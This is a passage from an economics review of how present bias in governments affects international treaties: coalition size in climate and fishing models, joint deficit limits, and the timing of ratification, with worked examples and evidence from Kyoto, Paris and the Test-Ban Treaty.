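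For a purely global problem, the convention is better for every state than the deep treaty only if at least 18 states share it. With ten states, the deep treaty has three members, who gain about 303 each, while the seven outsiders gain 825 each. The convention gives every state 450, so the outsiders prefer the deep treaty. For any given number of states, the convention also does worse as β approaches 1, because governments then accept hardly any increase in effort.

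A broad treaty whose duties vary with membership can do better than a narrow, deep one, even without present bias. In Harstad's version, each member gives the other members' payoffs a weight w between 0 and 1 when it sets its effort, and the largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/w members. In a deep treaty, w is 1. In the ten-state global example with β at 1, all ten states join if w is 2/9. Each makes an effort of 30, the same as a member of the three-state treaty, but total effort rises from 160 to 300. Every state gains 1,600, compared with 200 for a member of the narrow treaty and 600 for an outsider. The broad treaty is shallow only relative to the joint optimum, in which each of the ten members would make an effort of 100.

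Harstad uses this result to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris. Under Paris, governments choose their own pledges, which he argues leads them to give less weight to one another's interests. It also makes joining less demanding, which became more important as developing countries grew into large emitters. A deep treaty can still be the better choice if few states matter to the problem, or if many would take part whatever the terms. Members of the European Union, for example, cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the Union has joined.

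### When a large member leaves

In the 2025 version of their paper, Harstad and Kessler argue that their model explains why a coalition will not unravel if a member such as the United States leaves the Paris Agreement. In their fixed-mandate convention, a government signs to bind its own successors, and another state's departure changes neither this motive nor its obligations. The remaining members lose the benefit of the departing state's extra effort, but they cannot recover it by leaving too.

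A deep treaty also survives a single exit in the standard model, but in a weaker form. If one of three members leaves the purely global treaty, the other two still gain from belonging, but each cuts its effort from 30 to 20. The two treaties therefore differ in what the remaining members do, as well as in how many remain. A large state's exit would weaken a deep treaty more than in this example, because the remaining members would stop counting a larger share of the total harm.

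The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. No other state followed the first time, according to Gilson (2025), in *The Paris Climate Deal Gives Countries Options*. After President Trump announced the second withdrawal in January 2025, Gilson reported fears of a domino effect and said that Argentina's president was considering leaving. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, reported that 197 nations, but not the United States, were due to be represented at the United Nations climate summit that November.

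This fits the prediction but only weakly supports the commitment motive. Governments give up little by attending a summit or by staying in an agreement that lets them revise their own pledges without penalty. A stronger test would be whether the remaining governments kept their pledges at the same level after the exit.

### How much the formula depends on its assumptions

The formula treats all states as identical. Harstad finds that differences between states often make stable coalitions smaller, although payments between members can help. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions were stable only if they included states that benefit greatly from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and these states contribute little. Differences in present bias matter too, because the gain from self-commitment shrinks quickly as β rises. The value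 of (1 − β)² falls from 0.25 when β is 0.5 to 0.04 when β is 0.8 and 0.01 when β is 0.9.

The extra members also depend on the treaty being binding and on governments being unable to bind their successors at home. If governments could do so, the term (1 − β)² would drop out, and Harstad and Kessler show that the limit would be three again. If successors can break the treaty, it is less useful for self-commitment than the formula assumes.

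As with a fixed-mandate convention, starting immediately makes only a modest difference if the duty is permanent. If the treaty sets one level of effort that applies immediately and forever, a government with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.9 gives the whole stream of costs an average weight of 0.82, compared with 0.8 under a delayed start. At a spillover ratio of 0.05, this lowers the limit on membership from six to five. If the duty is one-off and due immediately, present bias adds no members.

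The assumption of linear harm is harder to judge. If each extra unit of pollution does the same harm, outsiders have no reason to change their emissions in response to what members do. If harm rises more steeply as pollution builds up, outsiders emit more when members cut back, which offsets part of the members' cuts. Without present bias, results vary widely once harm is not linear. Grabisch and colleagues cite a proof that coalitions have at most four members if benefits and costs are both quadratic. But *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) does not assume specific formulas for costs and benefits, and identifies conditions under which stable coalitions can be large.

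Climate risk may instead make coalitions smaller. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models a world in which temperature responds to emissions and may pass a tipping point. As the world warms, the gap between members' and outsiders' emissions widens and stable coalitions shrink. The threat of tipping increases free-riding and shrinks them further. A coalition that is stable when governments sign a treaty may therefore be too large to remain stable by the time the treaty's duties begin, a possibility that Harstad and Kessler's model rules out.

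### Large coalitions without present bias

Present bias is only one of several explanations for large treaties. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the small coalitions in the standard model come entirely from its two stability tests, especially the assumption that a departing state expects everyone else to stay. Other assumptions about how the other states would respond to a departure give very different coalition sizes.

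Suppose that states cannot return after leaving and that they are farsighted, meaning that each considers whether its exit would lead others to leave. In the purely global example, a coalition of three is stable and a coalition of four is not. A member of a five-state coalition therefore knows that if it leaves, a second member will follow and only three will remain. Staying is worth 800 per period over business as usual, and being outside a three-member treaty is worth 600, so it stays. Under the standard assumption, it would leave, because it would expect the other four to stay, which would be worth 1,200 to it. Repeating the farsighted argument, which does not involve present bias, gives stable coalitions of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 states, a sequence that Harstad takes from Ray and Vohra.

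A minimum participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only if enough states ratify it, can achieve more. If all ten states in the example must ratify, a single refusal blocks the treaty. Each state then gains 4,050 by joining and nothing by refusing, so all ten join. But the rule may not be believable. If one state refuses, the other nine would still gain 3,200 each by going ahead without it, so they have good reason to drop the rule. A state that expects them to do so can safely refuse. Some models of full cooperation go further and assume that any exit makes the whole coalition fall apart, which is doubtful for the same reason.

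A penalty for leaving can also hold a larger coalition together. Grabisch and colleagues find this in their model, where the penalty is either a payment or damage to a state's reputation. In the table for the purely global problem, a penalty of 150 per period is enough to keep a fourth member, and keeping a fifth requires 400. Trade sanctions against outsiders work in a similar way.

Battaglini and Harstad found that the length of a treaty can also give states a reason to join. If a state stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will join the next one. States invest less in green technology before each new round of bargaining, because a state that can cut emissions cheaply will be asked to cut more. The lower investment also hurts the state that stayed out, so it has more reason to join from the start.

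Governments may also use treaties to commit themselves for reasons unrelated to discounting. In one of Harstad's models, domestic firms invest in cleaner production only if they believe that the government will keep a strict policy, and joining a treaty makes them believe it. The condition for membership has the same form as the one above, with the gain from the firms' investment in place of (1 − β)². A large treaty on a mostly domestic problem could therefore form as easily because governments want to convince their own industries as because they want to restrain their successors. Governments with secure tenure could also want to convince their industries, but if present bias comes from electoral turnover, they should have little desire to restrain their successors.

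## Do other models of present-biased states agree?

Harstad and Kessler assume that each unit of pollution does the same harm and that a treaty fixes its members' duties permanently. Two other models of present-biased states make different assumptions. In one, states fish a shared stock and no treaty fixes later catches. Present bias can make full cooperation possible in this model. In the other, governments borrow from one another and may agree on limits to their deficits. Here, present bias can make the best joint rule looser than the rule each state would set for itself.

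### States that fish a shared stock

Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, extend a model from around 1980 in which several states catch fish from the same sea. The stock x is 1 when nobody fishes. If the states together catch C in one period, the next period begins with a stock of

(x − C)^g.

The growth exponent g lies between 0 and 1, and the stock recovers more slowly the closer g is to 1. For example, if the fleets leave 0.8 in the sea, the stock grows back to 0.894 when g is 0.5 but only to 0.809 when g is 0.95.

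Each state's benefit in a period is the logarithm of its catch, so a catch that is 1 percent larger is always worth the same amount. With these preferences, every state catches a fixed fraction of the stock. Let k = gδ/(1 − gδ). This is the value, to a state without present bias, of leaving 1 percent more fish in the sea, relative to catching 1 percent more today. A present-biased state uses βk instead. If n states fish separately, each one catches

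1/(n + βk)

of the stock. A coalition of m states that fish at the same time as the outsiders catches as much as one outsider, and its members share that catch equally. Each outsider therefore takes 1/(n − m + 1 + βk), and each member takes one m-th of that.

The table gives the total catch of three states as a percentage of the stock in each period, with g and δ both at 0.95.

| Arrangement | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
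|---|---|---|
| Three separate fleets | 24.5 | 39.3 |
| Two states cooperate, one stays out | 17.8 | 30.2 |
| All three cooperate | 9.8 | 17.8 |

Kwon (2006) had already found, in *Partial International Coordination in the Great Fish War*, that no coalition of more than two states is stable without present bias. In the example, a state that leaves the three-member coalition raises its own catch from 3.3 to 8.9 percent of the stock, which is worth more to it than the fish it loses later.

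With present bias, all the states may cooperate. Alderborn and Marín-Solano give these ranges for the same g and δ.

| States fishing | Values of β at which all of them cooperate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0036 to 0.8388 |
| 4 | 0.0066 to 0.6167 |
| 5 | 0.0093 to 0.4980 |
| 20 | 0.0502 to 0.1242 |

Their formula implies that 22 is the largest number of states that can all cooperate at these values of g and δ, whatever β is.

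Three states can cooperate fully with only a mild bias, but the larger groups need a bias so strong that it is hard to explain. If the bias comes from electoral turnover, β cannot fall below p, the governing party's chance of holding office in a later period. A party with an even chance has a β above 0.5, which allows full cooperation among three or four states but not five. For 20 states to cooperate fully, governing parties' chances of holding office in a later period would have to be below about one in eight.

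Larger coalitions also do not guarantee more fish, because present-biased members fish harder than patient ones even when they cooperate. Three states with a β of 0.8 all cooperate and catch 11.9 percent of the stock, while patient states form a two-member coalition and catch 17.8 percent. In the long run, the present-biased states keep the stock at 9 percent of its unfished level, compared with 2.4 percent for the patient states. At a β of 0.5, the heavier fishing exactly offsets the benefit of the larger coalition, and at any lower β the patient states keep more fish. The stock in this example is therefore largest when the bias is just strong enough to bring in the third state.

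### Why eight states may cooperate when five cannot

With eight states, the relationship between present bias and coalition size is less regular. Alderborn and Marín-Solano set δ at 0.97 and g at 0.96 and calculate which coalitions are stable at each β.

| β | Stable coalition sizes |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9952 | None |
| 0.4676 to 0.9952 | 2 |
| 0.3844 to 0.4676 | 3 |
| 0.3269 to 0.3844 | 3 and 8 |
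| 0.2936 to 0.3269 | 4 and 8 |
| 0.0332 to 0.2936 | 8 |
| 0.0272 to 0.0332 | 3 and 8 |
| 0.0138 to 0.0272 | 2 and 8 |
| 0.0056 to 0.0138 | 8 |
| Below 0.0056 | None |

Coalitions of five, six or seven are never stable, although all eight states can cooperate over a wide range of β. Stability depends on what a state gains and loses by belonging. It gains because its membership means one fewer independent fleet, which leaves more fish for everyone, but it loses because it has to share one fleet's catch with the other members. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show both amounts for a β of 0.35, on the logarithmic scale of the states' benefits.

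| Members | Gain from one fewer fleet | Cost of sharing the catch | Does belonging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.256 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.406 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.512 | No |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.595 | No |
| 6 | 0.621 | 0.662 | No |
| 7 | 0.707 | 0.719 | No |
| 8 | 0.821 | 0.768 | Yes |

The loss from sharing rises quickly at first and then levels off, because the second member halves each share while the eighth reduces each share by only an eighth. The gain rises faster and faster. The second state to join reduces the number of independent fleets from eight to seven, which makes little difference, but the eighth reduces it from two to one, which leaves nobody to race against.

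The two stable coalitions at this β have three and eight members. The eight states together catch 56 percent of the stock each period when three are members, and 17 percent when all are. States that join one at a time stop at three, because a fourth would lose by joining alone. The five outsiders would all gain if they joined together, so a minimum participation rule could help.

The other irregularity is that, as β falls, small coalitions appear at moderate values, disappear, and appear again when β is close to zero. Alderborn and Marín-Solano attribute this to two opposing effects of a lower β. A state that joins gives up part of its catch now and later, but the extra fish arrive only later, so a lower β makes joining less attractive. However, a lower β also makes existing members fish harder, which leaves them more room to cut back when another state joins. Over most of the range, the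 second effect is larger, so stronger bias favours cooperation. When β is close to zero, states care so little about later fish that the extra cutback hardly counts. Governments that discount the whole future by 97 percent or more are unlikely to exist, so the lower end of the table matters less in practice.

### Why the answer differs from Harstad and Kessler's

In Harstad and Kessler's model, present bias adds no members to a deep treaty on a purely global problem. Fishing a common stock is also such a problem, since any state can catch the fish that another leaves. In the fishing model, present-biased members choose each period's catch when that period comes, so no government fixes its successors' catch.

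A lower β makes cooperation easier because it makes leaving the coalition worse. Every state fishes harder when β is lower, so one more independent fleet does more damage. When one of three states leaves the coalition, the share of the stock left in the sea falls from 90 to 82 percent if β is 1, but from 82 to 70 percent if β is 0.5.

The effect persists when Alderborn and Marín-Solano measure welfare without the extra discount on the future but keep the heavier fishing. With gδ at 0.9, full cooperation is then stable when β is below about 0.85 for three states, 0.64 for four and 0.52 for five, close to the limits above. Foresight matters less than in Harstad and Kessler's model, because naive and sophisticated governments catch the same amount when benefits are logarithmic.

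This result assumes that the decision to join or leave is permanent. Alderborn and Marín-Solano compare belonging forever with staying out forever, so a government that leaves also takes its successors out. A present-biased government would rather leave for a single period, take a large catch and let its successor rejoin. Their formulas imply that if the other members allowed this, a government would gain from it in any coalition of three or more, at every β. The gain from having one fewer fleet for a single period is always below 1 on the logarithmic scale, while sharing a catch among three states lowers each state's payoff by about 1.1. Full cooperation is therefore stable only if a state that leaves cannot easily return, which depends on whether the other members would enforce its exclusion.

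The two models differ less if they make the same assumption about which parts of a treaty last. In the previous section's purely global example, business as usual is an effort of 10. If β is 0.5, a treaty that fixes duties in advance has three members, each making an effort of 60. Harstad and Kessler do not consider a treaty in which membership is permanent but members choose their joint effort again each period. In their set-up, such a treaty could have seven members, each making an effort of 70. A government deciding whether to belong from next period on faces an extra cost of 2,400, which it counts as 1,200. Belonging prevents harm worth 600 through the government's own extra effort and another 600 through the other members' response, so the government just breaks even.

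The seven-member treaty holds because it requires less than its members' present governments would like. They would want each successor to make an effort of 140, but most of them would leave a treaty that fixed this duty. Leaving duties open weakens the governments' commitment of their successors but gains members. The limit of three members in a purely global problem therefore comes partly from the nature of the problem and partly from the assumption that a treaty must require as much effort as its signatories want.

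*Present biased compared to time consistent preferences* (Wolff 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, reaches a similar conclusion in a model of states that invest in technology to cut emissions. Present bias lowers investment when each state acts alone, but a self-enforcing agreement can produce higher welfare with present-biased states than with unbiased ones if the states are sophisticated and have a high δ.

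### If the coalition moves first

So far, members and outsiders have chosen their catches at the same time. A coalition might instead announce its quotas first and let the outsiders respond. In Alderborn and Marín-Solano's model, such a coalition catches 1/(1 + βk) of the stock, however many members it has, and the outsiders compete for the rest.

This makes leaving less rewarding. With three states, β = 0.5 and g = δ = 0.95, an outsider facing a two-member coalition catches 14.6 percent of the stock, compared with 15.1 percent when everyone moves at once. The coalition's catch rises from 15.1 to 17.8 percent.

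Much larger groups can cooperate when the coalition moves first. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.99, seven states can then all cooperate whatever the growth exponent, but they never do when everyone moves at once. Under the welfare measure without the extra discount, at least one coalition is always stable, and for a low enough β the only stable coalition includes every state. The odd reappearance of small coalitions at very low β therefore depends on simultaneous moves.

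When all states move at once, full cooperation is easier to sustain if the stock grows back slowly. The effect reverses when the coalition moves first. With β at 0.66, five states can then all cooperate only if the stock grows back fairly quickly, with g below about 0.77.

In the three-state example, moving first helps the fish stock only if it brings the third state into the coalition. When a two-member coalition moves first, the total catch is 32.4 percent of the stock, compared with 30.2 percent when all three states move at the same time.

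The fishing model allows only one coalition and no payments between states, and because a catch of zero is infinitely bad in the model, no state would ever accept a complete ban. The evidence that impatience leads to overfishing is mixed, and it doesn't test whether present bias enlarges coalitions. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a suggestion that hyperbolic discounting by regulators helps explain the collapse of Canadian cod and Peruvian anchovy stocks. Impatient shrimp fishers in Brazil were more likely to use gear that overexploits the fishing grounds, but more impatient fishers in Zanzibar exploited theirs less, perhaps because they invested less in equipment.

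### Joint limits on government deficits

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* (Halac and Yared, 2018) examines whether present-biased governments should set limits on their deficits jointly or separately, when their borrowing affects other states through the interest rate. The model takes the group of states as given and assumes that every state obeys the rule, so it addresses how strict a joint rule should be but not how many states would accept it.

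The governments choose how much to spend now and how much to save or borrow. Each one sets a deficit limit before it learns how urgent its current spending needs are, and nobody else can verify that urgency. It weighs the present and future properly when it sets the limit, but when it later chooses how much to spend, it multiplies the value of the future by β and wants to overspend. A tight limit prevents this but also stops a government from meeting an urgent need.

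A government that sets its own limit takes the interest rate as given. If θ measures the urgency of its needs, it allows free choice up to a level θ* at which

(average θ among all cases at or above θ*) / θ* = 1/β.

Above θ*, the limit holds spending down. Lower values of β normally lead to tighter limits, and a government without present bias sets none.

In Halac and Yared's basic model, the governments can borrow only from one another, so they cannot all overspend at once. If all of them try, the interest rate rises until some prefer to lend. In one of their numerical cases, each government has revenue of 1 in each of two periods, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, benefits are logarithmic, and β is 0.5. Acting separately, every government then sets the tightest possible limit, which amounts to a balanced budget. The table shows, under these assumptions, how much a government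 spends in the first period.

| Urgency of need (θ) | All keep balanced budgets | One government alone drops its limit | All drop their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.15 |

A government that drops its limit alone can borrow at an interest rate of zero, so it never saves and usually overspends. If all the governments drop their limits, one that borrows 1 must repay 1.89. Governments that need little money then lend to those that need more, and the high rate prevents much of the overspending that the limits prevented before.

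Halac and Yared report that in this case all the governments are better off if they abandon their limits together. The improvement is small. Measured by the governments' own welfare before they learn their needs, dropping a limit alone lowers welfare by 0.094, while dropping all the limits together raises it by 0.005. Halac and Yared expect the gains to be modest in general, because the extra flexibility only helps governments smooth out shocks.

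When the bias is small, the opposite policy is better. Governments without present bias would set no borrowing limits on their own, but each can expect to gain if they all agree on a mild limit before they know their needs. A joint limit reduces borrowing and so lowers the interest rate, which helps the governments that borrow because their needs are most urgent. Any government could turn out to be one of them, so the lower rate works like partial insurance. A mild limit does negligible harm, because it only slightly restrains the largest borrowers.

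A high interest rate thus curbs overspending, but it also takes resources from the governments in greatest need. Halac and Yared prove that limits chosen jointly are tighter than limits chosen separately when β is close enough to 1, and looser when β is low enough. In the numerical example, the formulas imply that slightly loosening all the separately chosen limits helps if β is between 0.5 and about 0.95.

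Fiscal discipline in one state can even harm others. When the bias is large, governments that can impose tighter limits on themselves than the joint rule requires will do so. Their saving lowers the interest rate, which encourages the rest to borrow. Halac and Yared point to the euro area, where Germany's deficit fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent of GDP between 2003 and 2008, while Greece's rose from 7.8 to 10.2 percent. These figures fit the mechanism but cannot show how much of Greece's borrowing it caused.

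The same reasoning can justify a joint limit on surpluses, which no state would adopt alone. The limit makes governments with low needs spend more than they want, which raises the interest rate and restrains other governments.

Halac and Yared suggest that their argument also applies to environmental quotas, because looser quotas raise the price of polluting materials. But pollution also harms other states directly, not just through prices, which complicates the argument. Arvaniti and Jaakkola (2025), in *Environmental policy in the presence of bias and uncertainty*, adapt the model to the European Union's emissions trading scheme, in which firms must hold permits for their emissions. Governments also set a minimum level of green investment for themselves, either separately or together. A looser minimum raises the price of permits, which transfers money from high-emission to low-emission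 states and leads firms to cut emissions. The higher price may raise or lower a government's own green investment. Arvaniti and Jaakkola find no general answer to whether a minimum set together should be stricter than one set separately.

### When cooperation weakens discipline

Economists noticed much earlier that cooperation between governments can worsen a commitment problem at home. Rogoff (1985), in *Can International Monetary Cooperation be Counterproductive*, studied central banks that are tempted to create unexpected inflation in order to raise employment. A central bank that does this alone weakens its currency and makes imports more expensive, which partly deters it. If all central banks expand the money supply together, exchange rates need not move and the deterrent disappears. Workers and firms expect this and agree on higher wages, so inflation rises but employment does not.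 More generally, coordination can reduce welfare if it makes a government's promise to fight inflation less credible (Frankel 1988).

Taxes on capital raise a similar problem. As Harstad and Kessler recount, a government may promise low taxes to attract investment and then want to raise them once the factories are built. Competition for capital restrains it from doing so, so an agreement that ends this competition can weaken that restraint and discourage investment.

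Not every model with a domestic commitment problem has this result. *Can International Policy Coordination Really Be Counterproductive?* calls the common reading of Rogoff's paper misleading. In its model, wage contracts set in money terms give central banks the power to affect the real economy, and this domestic inefficiency is also the reason they pursue policies at one another's expense. Cooperation is then each central bank's best choice, whatever the others do, and it is not counterproductive. A domestic weakness therefore makes cooperation harmful only if cooperation also removes something that was limiting that weakness.

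### What depends on the kind of spillover

The models differ mainly in what happens to one state when the others give in to their present bias.

| Model | Effect on a state when others give in | Effect of present bias on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions with fixed duties (Harstad and Kessler) | Each extra unit of pollution does it the same harm | More members join if the problem is mostly domestic |
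| Shared fish stock (Alderborn and Marín-Solano) | It has fewer fish, and any further independent fleet does more damage | All states may cooperate, even though they share the stock completely |
| Government borrowing (Halac and Yared) | It faces a higher interest rate, which restrains its own borrowing | A strong bias makes the best joint limit looser than separate ones |

Each model requires a commitment that governments make in advance and cannot easily reverse: a permanent duty in the emissions model, permanent membership in the fishing model, and an enforceable limit in the deficit model. Without it, a present-biased government would take the immediate gain and leave restraint to its successor. The claim that present bias makes binding agreements useful to governments therefore does not depend on Harstad and Kessler's particular assumptions.

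Their prediction about coalition size is less general. In their model, stronger bias never shrinks a coalition as long as the treaty is binding, but it can in the fishing model. The limit of three members in a purely global problem also disappears if harm works differently or if members can reset their duties.

The strictness of a joint rule depends most on the kind of spillover between states. If other states' restraint only reduces the harm they do, a stricter rule helps everyone until what states give up outweighs the reduction in harm. If their restraint also makes the tempting activity cheaper, as saving makes borrowing cheaper by lowering interest rates, every government finds it harder to hold back, which removes part of the benefit. Applying these results to a new problem therefore requires knowing whether restraint by some states would make the activity more or less attractive to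 the others.

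## What does present bias do to ratification?

The models so far leave out ratification, which usually requires a legislature's approval months or years after signature. By then the burden of complying is closer, so a present-biased legislature may refuse a treaty it would have approved on the day of signature.

### Bargaining with a ratifier in the background

Political scientists call this a two-level game, a term from Robert Putnam's 1988 work. Harstad explains that a negotiator bargains with other states and plays a political game at home, and an agreement has to succeed in both. In Harstad's formal version, two states divide a fixed total of effort, and each state's ratifier may find effort more burdensome than its negotiator does.

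In the purely global example, each unit of effort prevents harm worth 10 in every state. Suppose two states negotiate over a total effort of 40, twice the business-as-usual level, which prevents an additional 200 in harm to each state. Each negotiator would accept a share of up to 22.4, and without ratifiers they agree on 20 each. Now suppose the legislature in one state counts an extra cost for every unit of effort.

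| Extra cost per unit, as the legislature sees it | Most effort it will approve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 20 each |
| 5 | 20.0 | 20 each |
| 10 | 18.3 | 18.3 for this state, 21.7 for the other |
| 15 | 17.0 | No agreement, because the other state would have to do 23.0 |

A moderately reluctant legislature gets its state better terms, but a very reluctant one blocks a deal that both negotiators want. States may therefore prefer a ratifier who is hard to please, but if both choose one, they risk reaching no agreement.

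In Harstad's model, the ratifier and the negotiator have different preferences. Present bias can produce the same conflict between two bodies with identical preferences if they decide at different times. For example, a duty might yield a benefit of 12 one period after its cost falls due. With β at 0.75 and δ at 1, a legislature voting before the cost is due would approve the duty at any cost up to 12, but a legislature voting when the cost is due would accept at most 9. If the duty costs 10, a negotiator who expects the later vote could use this limit to make the other side bear 1 unit of the cost.

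That requires negotiators to know what the legislature will accept. If they are unsure, they may agree on less demanding duties to improve the chance that every state ratifies, a result Harstad takes from Köke and Lange. Less demanding duties can attract more members.

### When today's policy becomes tomorrow's default

A ratifier may also hesitate because it expects trouble reversing its decision. Harstad models this with two parties that must both agree to any change of policy. Suppose a policy costs one party 0.3 per period and the other 0.7, while its benefit is the same for both and varies at random between 0 and 1. In the last period, the parties adopt the policy only if the benefit is above 0.7 and repeal it only if the benefit is below 0.3. If the benefit is between 0.3 and 0.7, they keep the policy they inherited.

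In the period before that, the high-cost party demands more than 0.7, because adopting the policy now could leave it stuck with the policy later. If δ is 1, its expected loss from being stuck is 0.08, which is half the square of the difference between the two costs, so it holds out for a benefit of 0.78. By the same reasoning, the low-cost party agrees to a repeal only if the benefit is below 0.22. The range of gridlock therefore widens from 0.3–0.7 to 0.22–0.78. (The chapter's summary formula leaves out the half, although its derivation includes it.)

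Present bias slightly reduces this effect. The expected loss from being stuck lies in the future, so a party with a β of 0.75 counts it as 0.06 instead of 0.08 and accepts the policy at a benefit of 0.76. Disagreement between the parties matters more, since the expected loss rises from 0.08 to 0.18 if their costs differ by 0.6 instead of 0.4.

The veto players who make a treaty hard to ratify also make it hard to repeal. Gridlock therefore has some benefit for a government that wants to bind its successors.

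### How the start date affects the vote

The 10-and-12 measure illustrates the timing problem. Suppose a government signs a treaty in period 0 and the legislature votes in period 1, with β = 0.75 and δ = 1 for both.

| When the duty starts | Value to the signing government | Value to the legislature in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1, by the calendar | 1.5 | -1 |
| Period 2, by the calendar | 1.5 | 1.5 |
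| One period after ratification | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The signing government values all three treaties equally if it assumes the legislature will ratify. The legislature refuses the first because its cost is immediate by the time of the vote. If a treaty's obligations start on a calendar date, that date therefore has to allow for the time ratification takes as well as the delay that made signing attractive.

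Counting from ratification avoids this problem but removes the deadline. Voting also has immediate drawbacks, such as the legislative time it takes and conflict with the affected industries, so a naive legislature can keep postponing the vote, just as a naive government can keep postponing signature.

Foresight shortens the delay but may not end it. If δ is 0.95, the treaty is worth about 1.00 to the legislature before subtracting the cost of voting. If that cost is 0.5, ratifying at once is worth 0.50, while leaving it to a successor that will ratify four periods later is worth 0.51. A sophisticated legislature therefore votes immediately only if it would otherwise expect to wait at least five periods.

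Starting the duty on a calendar date does not prevent naive delay either. Under the treaty whose duty starts in period 2, a naive legislature sees no harm in putting off the vote in period 1, because it expects to approve the treaty in period 2. But by then the duty is immediate, and the legislature refuses. A sophisticated legislature foresees this refusal and ratifies in period 1. A treaty could help both kinds of legislature by closing ratification one period before the duty starts.

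### Waiting for other states to ratify

A minimum participation rule can discourage free-riding, but it also changes when each legislature wants to vote.

Suppose that ten states must ratify before any of them is bound. A state that expects the others to take years loses nothing by waiting, because its own vote would not bring the treaty into force any sooner. Any immediate cost of voting, however small, is then a reason to wait, even for a sophisticated legislature. The last state's vote, however, brings the treaty into force for everyone. If the duties begin at once, that state faces the 10-and-12 measure as an immediate cost and values it at -1. The other nine could therefore ratify, believing that the cost was still in the future, and the treaty would never take effect.

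A gap of at least one period between entry into force and the first duty can persuade the last state to ratify, because it raises the value of ratifying from -1 to 1.5. Benefits from the other states' measures can also persuade it. If each of the other nine measures also brings the last state 1 in the following period, ratifying is worth 5.75 to it even without a gap. Minimum-participation rules therefore suit global problems better than mostly domestic ones. They also give the last state bargaining power, since it can ask for something in return for ratifying.

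The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including developed countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Almost a hundred states signed after the negotiations ended in 1997, but ratifications came slowly and the protocol took effect only in 2005 (Haftel and Thompson 2011, *Delayed Ratification*).

Present bias explains little of the delay in ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The emission limits began in 2008, so a legislature that voted in 2002 was considering a cost six years away. In July 1997, before the United States signed the protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy, and President Clinton never submitted the protocol for approval. Other states waited for detailed rules, which negotiators did not settle until 2001. After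 the United States rejected the protocol that year, the remaining states could not meet the 55 percent threshold without Russia. Russia's target required no cuts, but its government held out until late 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. Haftel and Thompson note that states in the climate negotiations have delayed ratification to gain leverage over those that ratified early.

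The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a stricter rule and has never entered into force. All 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors must ratify it, so each has a veto. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign when it opened. The ban would apply 180 days after the last of the 44 ratifies, so that state would have almost no delay between ratifying and being bound.

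But the American refusal is hard to attribute to present bias. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, so the treaty required no immediate change. Its main drawback was giving up the option to resume testing later, which a present-biased senator would discount. The Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favour when it needed 67. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. The two-thirds requirement and the opposing party's control of the Senate also contributed to the defeat.

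### Elections, legislatures and delay

Statistical studies show more clearly that domestic politics affects the timing of agreements, but they do not separate treaties with immediate duties from those with delayed ones.

Kleine and Minaudier (2019), in *Negotiating under political uncertainty*, followed 14,396 proposals for European Union laws introduced between 1976 and 2006. They counted an election as close if the two largest parties finished within five percentage points of each other. In the 60 days before a close election in one of the five largest member states, the odds that the Union would adopt a newly introduced proposal were 59 percent lower than when no election was near, and before a close election in a smaller state they were 33 percent lower. For proposals that had been under discussion for 100 days, the estimates imply reductions of 36 percent for the five largest states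 and 7 percent for the smaller ones.

These laws apply without separate ratification. Nearly all of them passed eventually, so the study measures delay rather than refusal. Kleine and Minaudier think that incumbents in a tight race avoid taking positions abroad that might contradict their campaign at home. If present bias comes from electoral turnover, a close race should instead make a government more eager to bind its successor, as long as the costs come later. The slowdown suggests that this motive is usually weaker than the wish to avoid controversy before an election, at least for routine legislation.

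Ratification also follows the electoral calendar, but differently in rich and poor countries. Cazals and Sauquet (2013), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, examined 48 global environmental treaties and 98 democracies from 1976 to 1999. Members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, ratified at a rate 31 percent higher than usual between six and twelve months after an election. Developing countries ratified at a rate 36 percent higher than usual in the six months before an election.

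Cazals and Sauquet attribute the difference to who pays. Environmental treaties impose costs on industry in rich countries, so leaders there wait to ratify until voters are least likely to punish them. Many treaties give developing countries lighter duties, and ratifying can bring them aid or goodwill in time for an election campaign. The developing-country result resembles the earlier case of a government that signs for an immediate reward, but a leader without present bias might do the same to win re-election.

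The result for rich countries fits the theory of delayed obligations less well. If a duty starts two years after ratification, a government that ratifies early in its term may have to carry it out itself, so a government trying to pass on the burden should ratify just before an election. Rich countries' governments more often ratified in the first year of their term, which suggests that they worried more about the political damage from the ratification vote than about the later burden of the duty.

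A larger body of evidence comes from investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Haftel and Thompson studied 2,595 of them, signed between 1959 and 2007. Nearly 80 percent had entered into force by the end of that period, and more than 90 percent of these did so within five years of signature. But a treaty that France and Chad signed in 1960 was still not in force in 2007.

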